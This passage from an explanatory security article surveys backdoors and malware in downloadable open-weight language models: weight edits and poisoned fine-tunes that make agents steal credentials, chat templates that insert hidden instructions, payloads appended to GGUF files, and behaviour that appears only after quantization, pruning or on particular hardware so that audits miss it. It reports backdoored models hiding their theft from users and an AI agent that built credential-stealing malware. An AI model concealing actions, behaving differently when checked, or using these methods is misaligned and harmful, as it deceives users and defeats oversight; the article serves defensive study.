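Here p(y) is the original model's probability for token y, and q(y) is the edited model's. D averaged 0.000015. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two models' probabilities for any token to √(D/2), so on these prompts the edit changed any token's probability by at most 0.3 percentage points on average. For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of the much older GPT-2 identically except for the random seed, and they differed by 0.0566, nearly 4,000 times as much.

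The planted output was a harmless one-word marker, which is much easier to plant than a useful attack. When Tanveer tried to make Phi-2 write a structured request to use a tool, it still failed after 10,000 steps. Eight prompts are also too few to show that the edited model writes essays or code as well as the original, or that it never produces the marker at the wrong time.

Phi-2 was also the most favourable case. Tanveer made similar attempts on 18 models, though some of the attempts didn't finish, and the marker appeared in eight of the models at the standard settings. Of the six models whose side effects Tanveer measured in the same way, only Phi-2 stayed within the chosen limit. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 33 to nearly 10,900, so users would notice the damage without a security tool.

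Even the Phi-2 backdoor was fragile. Rounding the edited weights to 8 bits stopped the exact marker from appearing, although Tanveer used a simpler kind of rounding than the kind used in GGUF files. The result still establishes that changing a tiny fraction of the weights can add a conditional behaviour with very little effect elsewhere, but not that anyone can do this to any model in six minutes.

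The edits by Zeng and colleagues come closer to a practical attack. They call their method Lazarus because it brings dormant neurons to life. In Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer so that, when the trigger was present, each one pushed the model towards the next token of an attacker's command. The edited model produced the whole command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model working as a coding agent, found the underlying idea in February 2026.

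Success varied by model here as well. On Qwen3.6-27B, the edit succeeded 51% of the time when fitted to 23 examples and 83.7% when fitted to about 2,400. The edited model still scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks. These success rates come from recorded sessions. The command also has to match the format that the victim's software expects, and in a format the researchers had not used when making the edit, the model produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

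An attacker who breaks into a publisher's account or storage could also make the same edit, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The backdoored model would then appear under a name the user had good reason to trust.

### Models that can use tools

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent than in a chat, where the user can at least read the altered text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a program that runs commands on the user's computer. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out. Popular agent programs can run local models this way and often give them access to files, passwords and the internet. A command of a few tokens can then do as much damage as the user's account permits.

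Pallakonda and colleagues at Armada planted the SilentCall backdoor in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning them on software tasks. Once the date in the standing instructions reached a chosen year, the models carried out the requested task but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Six poisoned versions did this in 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 test requests with a trigger date, and in at most 0.6% of the same requests with an earlier date. On ordinary requests, they made the right tool call about 88% to 90% of the time, slightly more often than models fine-tuned on the clean data alone.

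The user would see a normal reply about the legitimate work, and none of the replies in the main test mentioned the extra action. The models had learned to leave it out because the replies in the poisoned examples did. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the original Qwen model a conversation in which the same action had already taken place, it mentioned the action in more than 90% of its replies.

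A user who read every tool request before approving it could still catch the theft. But the malicious request nearly always came alongside a legitimate one, and Pallakonda and colleagues also expect people to stop checking once an agent has worked well for a while. A user might have had months of good experience with the model before the chosen year arrived.

Across 18 benchmarks, SilentCall's poisoned 8-billion-weight versions scored about the same as the original, while the 4-billion-weight versions lost roughly six points. A careful user might notice that loss but could easily attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning.

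In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the software security company JFrog, trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B in about three hours on a single Apple M2 Max chip. The trigger was the availability of a tool for running commands, rather than a date or a phrase. On the first turn of a conversation, the model used the tool to send a dummy secret, which the researchers had placed in its environment, to an outside server. It then answered the user normally.

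They tested the adapter in 45 combinations of tool formats and computer set-ups. As intended, it issued the command in all 40 that included a tool and did nothing unusual in the five that didn't. Where the theft could not succeed, for example because there was no network, the command failed without a visible error. The original Qwen model never attempted anything similar in 24 comparable tests. Someone who tried the poisoned model in a plain chat window, as many people do with a new download, would have seen an ordinary assistant.

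Two common precautions gave little protection. In 20 trials, Haryati and Zychlinski gave the model standing instructions not to do this kind of thing, and it still did it every time. They also ran it in a container, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and the secret still got out even though nearly all network access was blocked. When they asked the model directly what it had done, its answers revealed nothing in ten trials.

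This attack is easier to detect than SilentCall because the model issues the same command at the start of every conversation in which it has the tool. Anyone who logs the agent's commands can see it on the first day. With a tool format that was missing from the training data, the model acted in only two of nine tests.

Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for less than $50. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made a coding agent download and run a program that sent the project's stored credentials to an attacker. ProjectDiscovery reported that this happened every time the prompt contained the phrase and never when it didn't.

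In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same risk for coding agents, where either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model can lead to malicious code running on the victim's computer. Poisoned datasets are a particular concern for hobbyists, who may fine-tune a clean model on public data and unknowingly plant a backdoor in their own copy.

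### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers built all of these backdoors to study them. The backdoors' success rates show that the techniques can work, but not how many models on a hub contain a backdoor. PoisonGPT was also a demonstration, although it reached people outside the research team.

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft had not seen attackers using Lazarus when it published the method in November 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because the observation covers one technique that had just become public.

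The lack of reported attacks is more reassuring about some kinds of backdoor than others. Stolen credentials leave traces, such as network traffic and misused accounts, so a large campaign to steal them would probably come to light eventually, though an investigator might blame a bad website or a careless user before suspecting the weights. A backdoor that made a model recommend a certain product, or write slightly weaker code for certain companies, would leave no such traces, and its victims would probably take the result for an ordinary mistake.

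An easier attack is to distribute a model file that runs malicious code as soon as someone loads it. Haryati and Zychlinski point to such files, which JFrog found on public hubs in 2024. The attacker doesn't need a poisoned dataset, a trigger, or a victim who gives the model access to tools.

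## Malicious code, templates and data packaged with the weights

A model can harm its user even if its weights are unchanged from the developer's release. The download usually includes a configuration file and a chat template, and sometimes Python code. Attackers have used all of these. Several of their attacks reached public hubs and were apparently meant to steal from whoever ran the model, unlike the backdoors that researchers planted in weights.

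A user's exposure depends on their software. People who run GGUF files in llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio normally don't run any Python code packaged with a model, because these runtimes have their own code for each kind of model they support. Their main risks are the chat template and harmful instructions on the download page or in the model's replies. Researchers and many developers load models with Python libraries such as PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers, which give an attacker more ways to attack.

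### Weight files that run code when loaded

For years, people saved PyTorch models with pickle, Python's general-purpose tool for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and these instructions can include calls to Python functions. An attacker can therefore add a call that runs a command on the user's computer while the file loads, before the model generates any text.

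In 2024 JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded, none of which Hugging Face had detected, according to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Most appeared to be harmless experiments by researchers or curious users, but JFrog considered ten "truly malicious". One especially concerning model opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone run commands on the victim's computer remotely. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that another security company, ReversingLabs, later found two more models that did this. Rapid7 found pickle files on the site that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer and spy on its user.

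*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a cruder example, uploaded on 27 March 2026. The configuration file described a Qwen2 model with 24 layers, but the weights file was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. Real weights for that configuration would have taken up around 300 megabytes, so the size alone showed that the file was fake. The page recorded 108 downloads in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished, because the attacker had used an old PyTorch format that PyTorch could still open but the scanners couldn't read. Researchers had already published this method of evading the scanners.

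From version 2.6, PyTorch's default setting blocks malicious pickles of the kind JFrog found in a November 2026 campaign, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Users are still at risk if they have an older version or turn the setting off, as some old models require.

Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to carry out. A file contains a short description of each matrix (its name, size and position in the file) followed by the numbers themselves. The loader also rejects a file if the matrices in the description don't fill it exactly, as Düzgün points out, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

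These guarantees cover only the loading of that one file. A safetensors file can still hold backdoored weights, and the same repository can contain a malicious template, configuration file or Python script. GGUF files don't contain pickled instructions either, but they can have extra data at the end.

### Code that the user agrees to run

Transformers has built-in code for popular kinds of model. A model with an unusual design may come with its own Python files, which Transformers runs only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. This code can do anything the user's account can do, including reading files and sending them elsewhere. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of running code supplied with models, and it identifies the practice as a critical security concern.

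A campaign that began in September 2026 depended entirely on this option. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's computer, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

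The 31 repositories had over 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular accounted for 28,412 of them by 28 October. Hugging Face's scanners missed the threat because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful code was ordinary Python. Pluto discovered the first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

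The attacker mainly targeted servers with graphics cards rather than home computers, and seems to have earned little. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

Custom code can also do harm without touching anything outside the model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put a backdoor in the code that defines how a model does its calculations. If h(x) is the list of numbers that one layer produces for the input x, the altered code computes:

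h′(x) = h(x) + T(x) × s

T(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so without the trigger the model works exactly as before. The fixed list s pushes the model towards what the attacker wants. To calculate s, Briglia and colleagues ran two small sets of prompts, one with the target idea and one without. They then subtracted the second set's average from the first's. Abliteration also relies on finding a direction in these numbers.

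In tests on models that handle both images and text, the method could bias answers, rankings and generated pictures. Although s is stored among the weights, it has no effect without the added code. Someone who reads that code looking for network connections or access to files would find only a small piece of arithmetic.

Refusing custom code should block both kinds of attack, but for a time the setting for refusing it did not work reliably. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code during an ordinary load, even when the user had switched `trust_remote_code` off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (Tarre, 2026, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*). Storing the weights as safetensors would not have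 helped, because the malicious part was in the configuration file.

No setting in the software protects a user who follows a download page's instructions to run a malicious program. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which the security company HiddenLayer found on 7 May 2026. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function that was named like a file integrity check but downloaded and ran malware. The malware worked only on Windows, where it took screenshots and stole browser passwords, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets.

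The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these figures were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Some of these accounts also followed another publisher, which in April had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical script. Five of the six had GGUF in their names, and one of those was supposedly an uncensored model, so the attacker was apparently targeting hobbyists too.

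According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested a credential-stealing model on 24 November. Who directed the agent is unknown. The model was described as a tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, and it contained malicious Python files, malicious pickles and a chat template written to run code.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and sent its own passwords to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog could read them. Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 were presented as usable models, and the others were tests or places to store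 stolen data.

### Chat templates that change the conversation

The agent's template was an attempt to escape from the template language and run commands on the computer. This used to work in some software. For example, llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates without restrictions until a researcher reported the problem in 2024 and its maintainers fixed it. Transformers also renders templates in a restricted environment, but some server software does not. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, render templates without Python, so an attacker has no Python to reach through the template.

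None of these restrictions stop a template from doing its normal job, which is to write the text that the model reads. Fogel and colleagues used this to build a backdoor without changing any weights. If m is the conversation, R(m) is the text that the original template produces and P is a hidden instruction, their altered template produces:

R′(m) = P followed by R(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

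R′(m) = R(m) otherwise

The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. The hidden instruction doesn't appear in the chat window. It comes before any standing instructions set by the user or the application, and models learn to treat text in that position as authoritative. The attacker doesn't have to train anything, and can choose a trigger that users are likely to type anyway, such as a polite request for care or precision.

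Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original template and with the altered one, in both cases with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase. In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of the four conditions.

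Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and 15% when the altered template was used and its trigger was present. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original on average. All answers were marked the same way, so strict marking can't explain the fall. The wrong answers were fluent and sounded confident. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answers gave Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*.

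The attack's effect varied widely between models. Under attack, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still got 67.6% right. Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more reliably. For example, accuracy under attack fell from 19.2% for the smallest Llama to 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues suggest that templates can more easily exploit models that are better at following instructions. They did not establish that this is the cause, but it is plausible because the model receives the hidden text as just another instruction.

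In the second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, models did so in about 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in text that a web page would not display, and 67% when they had to encode the address. No model produced the address unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present.

When Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the models, the success rates differed by less than 5% on average across four runtimes: llama.cpp, Ollama, and the server programs vLLM and SGLang.

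The attack is more serious when the model can act as an agent. In one demonstration, a shopping agent running an altered Qwen3-14B bought two items from a mock shop. As soon as the payment form appeared, it sent the card number, security code and address to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. This happened in all four trials with a payment form and in none of the three without one. In another, a coding agent secretly inserted a link to an attacker's script into a web application, which would harm the application's users as well as the person running the model.

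These are small trials, but Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 test episodes with three models on two standard benchmarks for agent security. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with Qwen3-8B, and in at most 0.8% of episodes without the trigger. Qwen3-8B's lower figure is not good evidence that it recognised the attack, because it often ran out of room for its reasoning or focused on the user's task. On Agent Security Bench, the Mistral model followed the hidden instruction in 83% of triggered episodes.

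The benchmarks' own defences helped little. Most are designed to stop a model obeying instructions in a web page or email, whereas the template's instruction is in place before the agent reads either. One defence lowered the Mistral model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans did not flag the models, because they checked for malware, unsafe pickles and other dangerous files, and a template does not fall into any of these categories. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

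Unlike weights, a template is readable, so a user can extract it from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one the developer published. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, few enough that a hub could plausibly review them all. But differences are often innocent, because publishers fix errors and add features. The same comparison would also have revealed the outdated template that spoiled Fafuła's first run. An attacker can also encode the trigger or scatter the logic across the template, which would get past a scanner that looks for familiar patterns and perhaps a hurried human reader.

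### Data appended to the file

A GGUF file lists where each matrix starts and how large it is, so it is easy to calculate where the model ends:

end of model = start of weights section + largest value of (offset + size) over all matrices

Runtimes ignore anything after that point, so an attacker can append a program there without changing how the model loads or what it writes, and the user gets no warning. The program can't run unless something else reads it out of the file and starts it.

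Düzgün found an attack that combined appended data with a chat template. The account Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Twelve were empty and had the names of models people were expecting. The other two held supposedly uncensored models, one of which had a name that made it look like a conversion of huihui-ai's work. Both files ended with a Windows program, but their templates were still clean.

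On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that told the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it. Anyone who had downloaded a model before that date had the program on their computer but not the template that would prompt them to run it. If someone checked the template on 25 November and recommended the model to a friend, the friend could have downloaded it with the new template.

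The program, called ollie, could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. In one file, Mir2k had put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program at the end of a model file with a template activated days later.

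A second account, timdedid, used only the template. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, supposedly uncensored and intended for cybersecurity work. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The script was no longer available, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it would have done.

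When Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of the five models. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the site then disabled them all, but the count had reached 2,807 by 28 November. A copy of one timdedid model was still available in Ollama's library at that point.

### How common malicious models are

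Düzgün found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 655,000. Most of those repositories couldn't have carried this attack, so the rate among those that could is higher. Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, which gives a rate of about one in 45,000.

Both accounts presented their models as uncensored, and the rate is higher still among such models. 10a Labs had counted 11,635 uncensored models and compressed copies by early March. Five among that many would be about one in 2,300, though the true rate in November was probably lower because the number of uncensored models had been growing fast. None of these figures is one person's chance of downloading a malicious model, because people don't choose repositories at random. A user who sticks to well-known publishers probably faces a much smaller risk than one who tries new uploads from unfamiliar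 accounts.

The other difficulty is how much the scan could detect:

number of malicious repositories = number found / share of them that the scan can detect

Düzgün scanned for suspicious templates and data hidden in files, but nobody has measured what share of such tampering the scan catches. If it caught half, about ten repositories contained such tampering. The scan would probably have missed Pluto's counterfeit Qwen2 models, because their malicious part was a Python script. It detects no backdoors in the weights, so it provides no information about how many exist.

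The scan also covered only a single day, after Hugging Face had removed many of the malicious models that others had found. The incidents reported between March and November 2026 include at least 46 malicious repositories: the fake Qwen2 model from March, the imitation of Privacy Filter and six related repositories, Pluto's 31, the two models from the AI agent and Düzgün's five. That count depends on where security companies happened to look.

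Download counts are an even less reliable measure of how many people were harmed. Automated systems and security researchers download models too, and attackers can inflate the numbers. Many real users of the Mir2k models would have had the wrong operating system, or would have thought it odd that every answer started with a command. The timdedid models could run their script only through an agent with access to PowerShell. The clearest sign of actual victims in these cases is the payments to the attacker's wallet in Pluto's investigation, which showed that the mining program had run on somebody's hardware.

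## Why a model that was checked can behave differently when it runs

Few people who run models at home test them properly first. Most rely on testing by others, such as the developer, independent researchers or the many people who downloaded the model earlier. Those tests can show that a user's copy is safe only if it behaves the same way as the model that was tested.

In computer security, this is the problem of time of check and time of use. A guard inspects a parcel, somebody swaps it, and the guard lets the wrong parcel through. A publisher can swap part of a model too, as Mir2k did by replacing chat templates four days after uploading the files. But a model's behaviour can also change when nobody tampers with it after the check. If θ stands for the published weights and A for the expert's machine, the expert's tests are evidence about:

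behaviour(θ, A)

The user gets:

behaviour(T(θ), B)

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well when an expert checks it but badly when a user runs it. The attacker can do this by predicting either what people will do to the weights before running them, such as quantization, or what machine the user will have. The attacker doesn't need a secret phrase or any access to the model after publishing it.

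### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Quantization matters most for home users, because nearly all of them run quantized models. An expert with a powerful server doesn't need to quantize and may well test only the full-precision weights.

Rounding discards information, so two different models can become identical. Suppose a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. Everything from 0.25 to 0.35 becomes 0.3, and the same happens around every other step:

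| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Published model | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.54 |
| Either model after rounding | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

An attacker can exploit this rounding by first training a malicious model and working out how far each weight can move without rounding differently. If the quantizer stores a weight w as q = round(w/s), w can be anywhere between s(q − ½) and s(q + ½). The attacker then trains the model to behave well again, keeping every weight inside its range. The resulting model behaves well at full precision but still rounds to the malicious one. Each change is small, but across billions of weights the changes are enough to hide the bad behaviour.

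Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this with large language models, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. One of their models wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision but less than 3% of the time after a common kind of 8-bit rounding.

That attack didn't work on the usual GGUF formats, known as k-quants. A k-quant converter tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest total error, so moving one weight can change how its neighbours round. The attacker therefore can't calculate exact ranges. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that approximate ranges are good enough. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their results for Llama in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. Each row describes a separately altered model.

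| Behaviour | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Ordinary requests refused with an excuse | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the model altered to write insecure code looked safer than the original, so someone choosing by published test results would have preferred it. When the model was quantized, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.7% to 64.6%. An attacker also doesn't have to guess which format people will use. A single altered model wrote secure code 100% of the time at full precision, but only 11.3% to 44.4% of the time across nine k-quant formats. In another experiment, altered versions of four small chat models complied with at most 15% of harmful requests before conversion to Q4_K_M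 and with 75% to 94% afterwards.

The volunteer who converts such a model does nothing wrong and probably doesn't know that the conversion will bring out malicious behavior. A suspicious user who repeated the conversion from the published weights would get the same malicious file. But the attacker must control the full-precision weights, so an honest conversion of Microsoft's own Phi release carries much less risk than one of a fine-tuned or uncensored derivative from an unfamiliar publisher.

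Later attacks are stronger. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several attacks on the same models, averaging results over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. After quantization, the 2024 method made Qwen2.5-3B mention McDonald's in 22.0% of its answers, compared with 76.4% for the method from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026).

*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general attack. Quantization, pruning and merging all shift a model's weights, and an attacker can imitate these shifts with simple random changes. Zhan and colleagues trained models to behave well with exactly the published weights and badly when the weights shifted in any of these ways. They tested three kinds of bad behaviour in four models after 13 kinds of conversion. The attack succeeded more than 20% of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations. In the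 two models they report in most detail, it succeeded at most 6% of the time before conversion.

The results for GGUF varied by model and by type of alteration. In Q4_K_M, the altered Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's in 92% of answers, but the version meant to lose its safeguards complied with only 11% of harmful requests, compared with 6% before. After conversion, Qwen3-4B mentioned McDonald's in 10% of answers and complied with 45% of harmful requests. Some altered models also lost about a tenth of their benchmark performance before any conversion, which a careful tester might notice.

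### Defences against quantization attacks

One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which pushes some weights out of the ranges the attacker chose. In the GGUF experiments by Egashira and colleagues, noise restored the original level of code security, but the right amount depended on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked for Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001 and began to get worse at 0.001. Noise seems unlikely to help against the *All-in-One* attack, because Zhan and colleagues used random noise to imitate quantization during training.

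Seo and colleagues propose a repair instead. They give each part of the full-precision and quantized models the same input, measure how the outputs differ, and correct the quantized one:

corrected output = quantized output + P(full-precision output − quantized output)

P keeps only the main directions in which the outputs differed on 50 harmless prompts. The correction is an adapter, and a small one increased the model's memory use by about 3%. With the largest adapter, most attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, and the worst average was 11.3%. One attack plants a few very large weights, which stretch the scale of a block so far that its other weights round to zero. It succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence, 58.7% with noise and 0.3% with the largest adapter.

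This is promising, but it isn't yet much use to someone with a GGUF file. Seo and colleagues didn't test it on GGUF formats or against attackers who knew about the repair. Building the adapter also requires the full-precision model, which many home users can't run. And the method relies on the full-precision model being trustworthy, so it would preserve an ordinary backdoor in that model.

### Behaviour that appears after pruning or fine-tuning

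Pruning shrinks a model by setting its least important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) put bad behaviour in weights that pruning would probably keep and the correction for it in weights that pruning would probably remove. They tested five models with the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a program for running models on servers.

The altered Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and 93.0% after one method removed half its weights. The same pruning raised the unaltered model's rate from 7.7% to 22.0%, so pruning alone explains only a small part of the increase. In other experiments, pruned models refused up to 98.7% of ordinary requests or put a chosen word in up to 99.5% of answers. The researchers found no complete defence. Users of LM Studio or Ollama seldom prune models themselves, but someone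 who prepares the files they download might.

Hobbyists are more familiar with fine-tuning, and expect it to teach a model only what is in their own dataset. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, trained small models so that other people's harmless fine-tuning would activate hidden behaviour. An altered Phi-2 inserted an advertising phrase in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning, 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions. An attacker can't choose the user's dataset, and so can't be sure the attack will work.

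Gloaguen and colleagues also altered Llama-3.2-3B so that it would lose its safeguards when a user fine-tuned it. The altered model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 55.5% and 94.7% afterwards, depending on which of four datasets they used. Fine-tuning also made the ordinary Llama model less safe, as earlier work on harmless fine-tuning would suggest, but that model complied with between 11.0% and 42.7% of the requests. A hobbyist who noticed the problem would probably blame the dataset or their own settings, and would have little reason to suspect the download unless they fine-tuned a clean model for comparison.

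### The same weights on different machines

Two computers can give different answers from identical files. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

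Language models add up thousands of numbers at a time, often in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Chips and software vary in how they divide up these sums, which can change how the results are rounded. The differences are normally tiny and harmless, but they can occasionally change a word in the output.

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers computed inside Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms, including Nvidia graphics processors, Google's AI chips, Intel and AMD server processors and Apple computers. Nearly every pair of platforms differed measurably. Four Apple computers differed from one another when they ran the model on their graphics processors, as people usually do for speed, but matched when they used their main processors.

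FloatDoor uses these differences as a trigger. Loose and colleagues trained two adapters and merged them into the model's weights. One enlarges the differences between chosen platforms until they form a clear signal, and the other makes the model's answers depend on that signal. In a simple test, the model had to begin its answer with an invisible character that identified the platform it was running on. It produced the right character 92% to 99% of the time across five groups of two or three platforms. Scores on two standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

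They then trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code when it ran on one Nvidia chip, the A100, but not when it ran on another, the H200, which represented an auditor's machine. On deliberately difficult programming tasks, 49.0% of the code was vulnerable on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. Before the training, the rate was 11.8%. The auditor would have seen only a slightly higher rate, perhaps within the range of ordinary variation.

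The attacker needs access to the target platform and at least one other, and Loose and colleagues tested the attack only with particular software, processing one request at a time. The attack is also fragile. For the model that inserted invisible characters, switching to 32-bit arithmetic or removing the smallest tenth of its weights reduced the share of prompts on which both machines produced the right character from 100% to below 1%. Converting the model to GGUF changes nearly every weight, so it would probably break this version of the attack too. An attacker might be able to design around these obstacles, but Loose and colleagues left that for later work.

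*Weight2Shell*, published in November 2026 by the security company CertiK, is closer to a home user's situation because the harmful behaviour appears on a Mac. The researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an altered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and typed a greeting. The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on an M5 Max Mac, but replied politely and opened nothing when it ran on an Nvidia A100. The weight files had the same fingerprint on both machines, and the model contained no code that looked up the name of the device.

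Weight2Shell relies on machines treating numbers extremely close to zero differently. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers of size 2⁻¹³⁰ on the A100 and the Mac. The A100 gave the correct result every time, and the Mac always gave zero. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), such a value can determine whether a neuron in the model stays active. CertiK first taught the model to request the tool, then trained a gate that blocks the request on the A100 but not on the Mac.

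Opening Calculator is harmless, but the same method could run any other program the agent had permission to run. The greeting is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the attack works. CertiK did its arithmetic test in PyTorch, but runtimes based on llama.cpp have their own code for these calculations, so the altered model might behave differently in them.

### Checking the file on the machine that will run it

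Zhan and colleagues urge people to evaluate models in the form they will use, and CertiK recommends auditing a model where it will run. This quickly becomes unmanageable for an expert who publishes a review, because nine GGUF formats on 23 platforms make 207 combinations for one model, without counting different runtimes. The expert can more realistically state which file, runtime and machine they used, so that readers can see how far their own set-up differs.

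Users can test the GGUF file itself on their own machine, with questions from their ordinary work and in the runtime they intend to use, and then keep that copy instead of downloading it again. This would quickly expose a model that mentioned McDonald's in most of its answers or refused a quarter of ordinary requests. The user doesn't have to guess a trigger, because the conversion has already activated the behaviour.

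Insecure code is much harder to notice because it usually works. The user would need to run a security scanner on the model's code and compare the results with a baseline, since more than a quarter of the original Llama's code had detectable vulnerabilities too. The obvious baseline is the full-precision model, but it is often too big for the user's computer.

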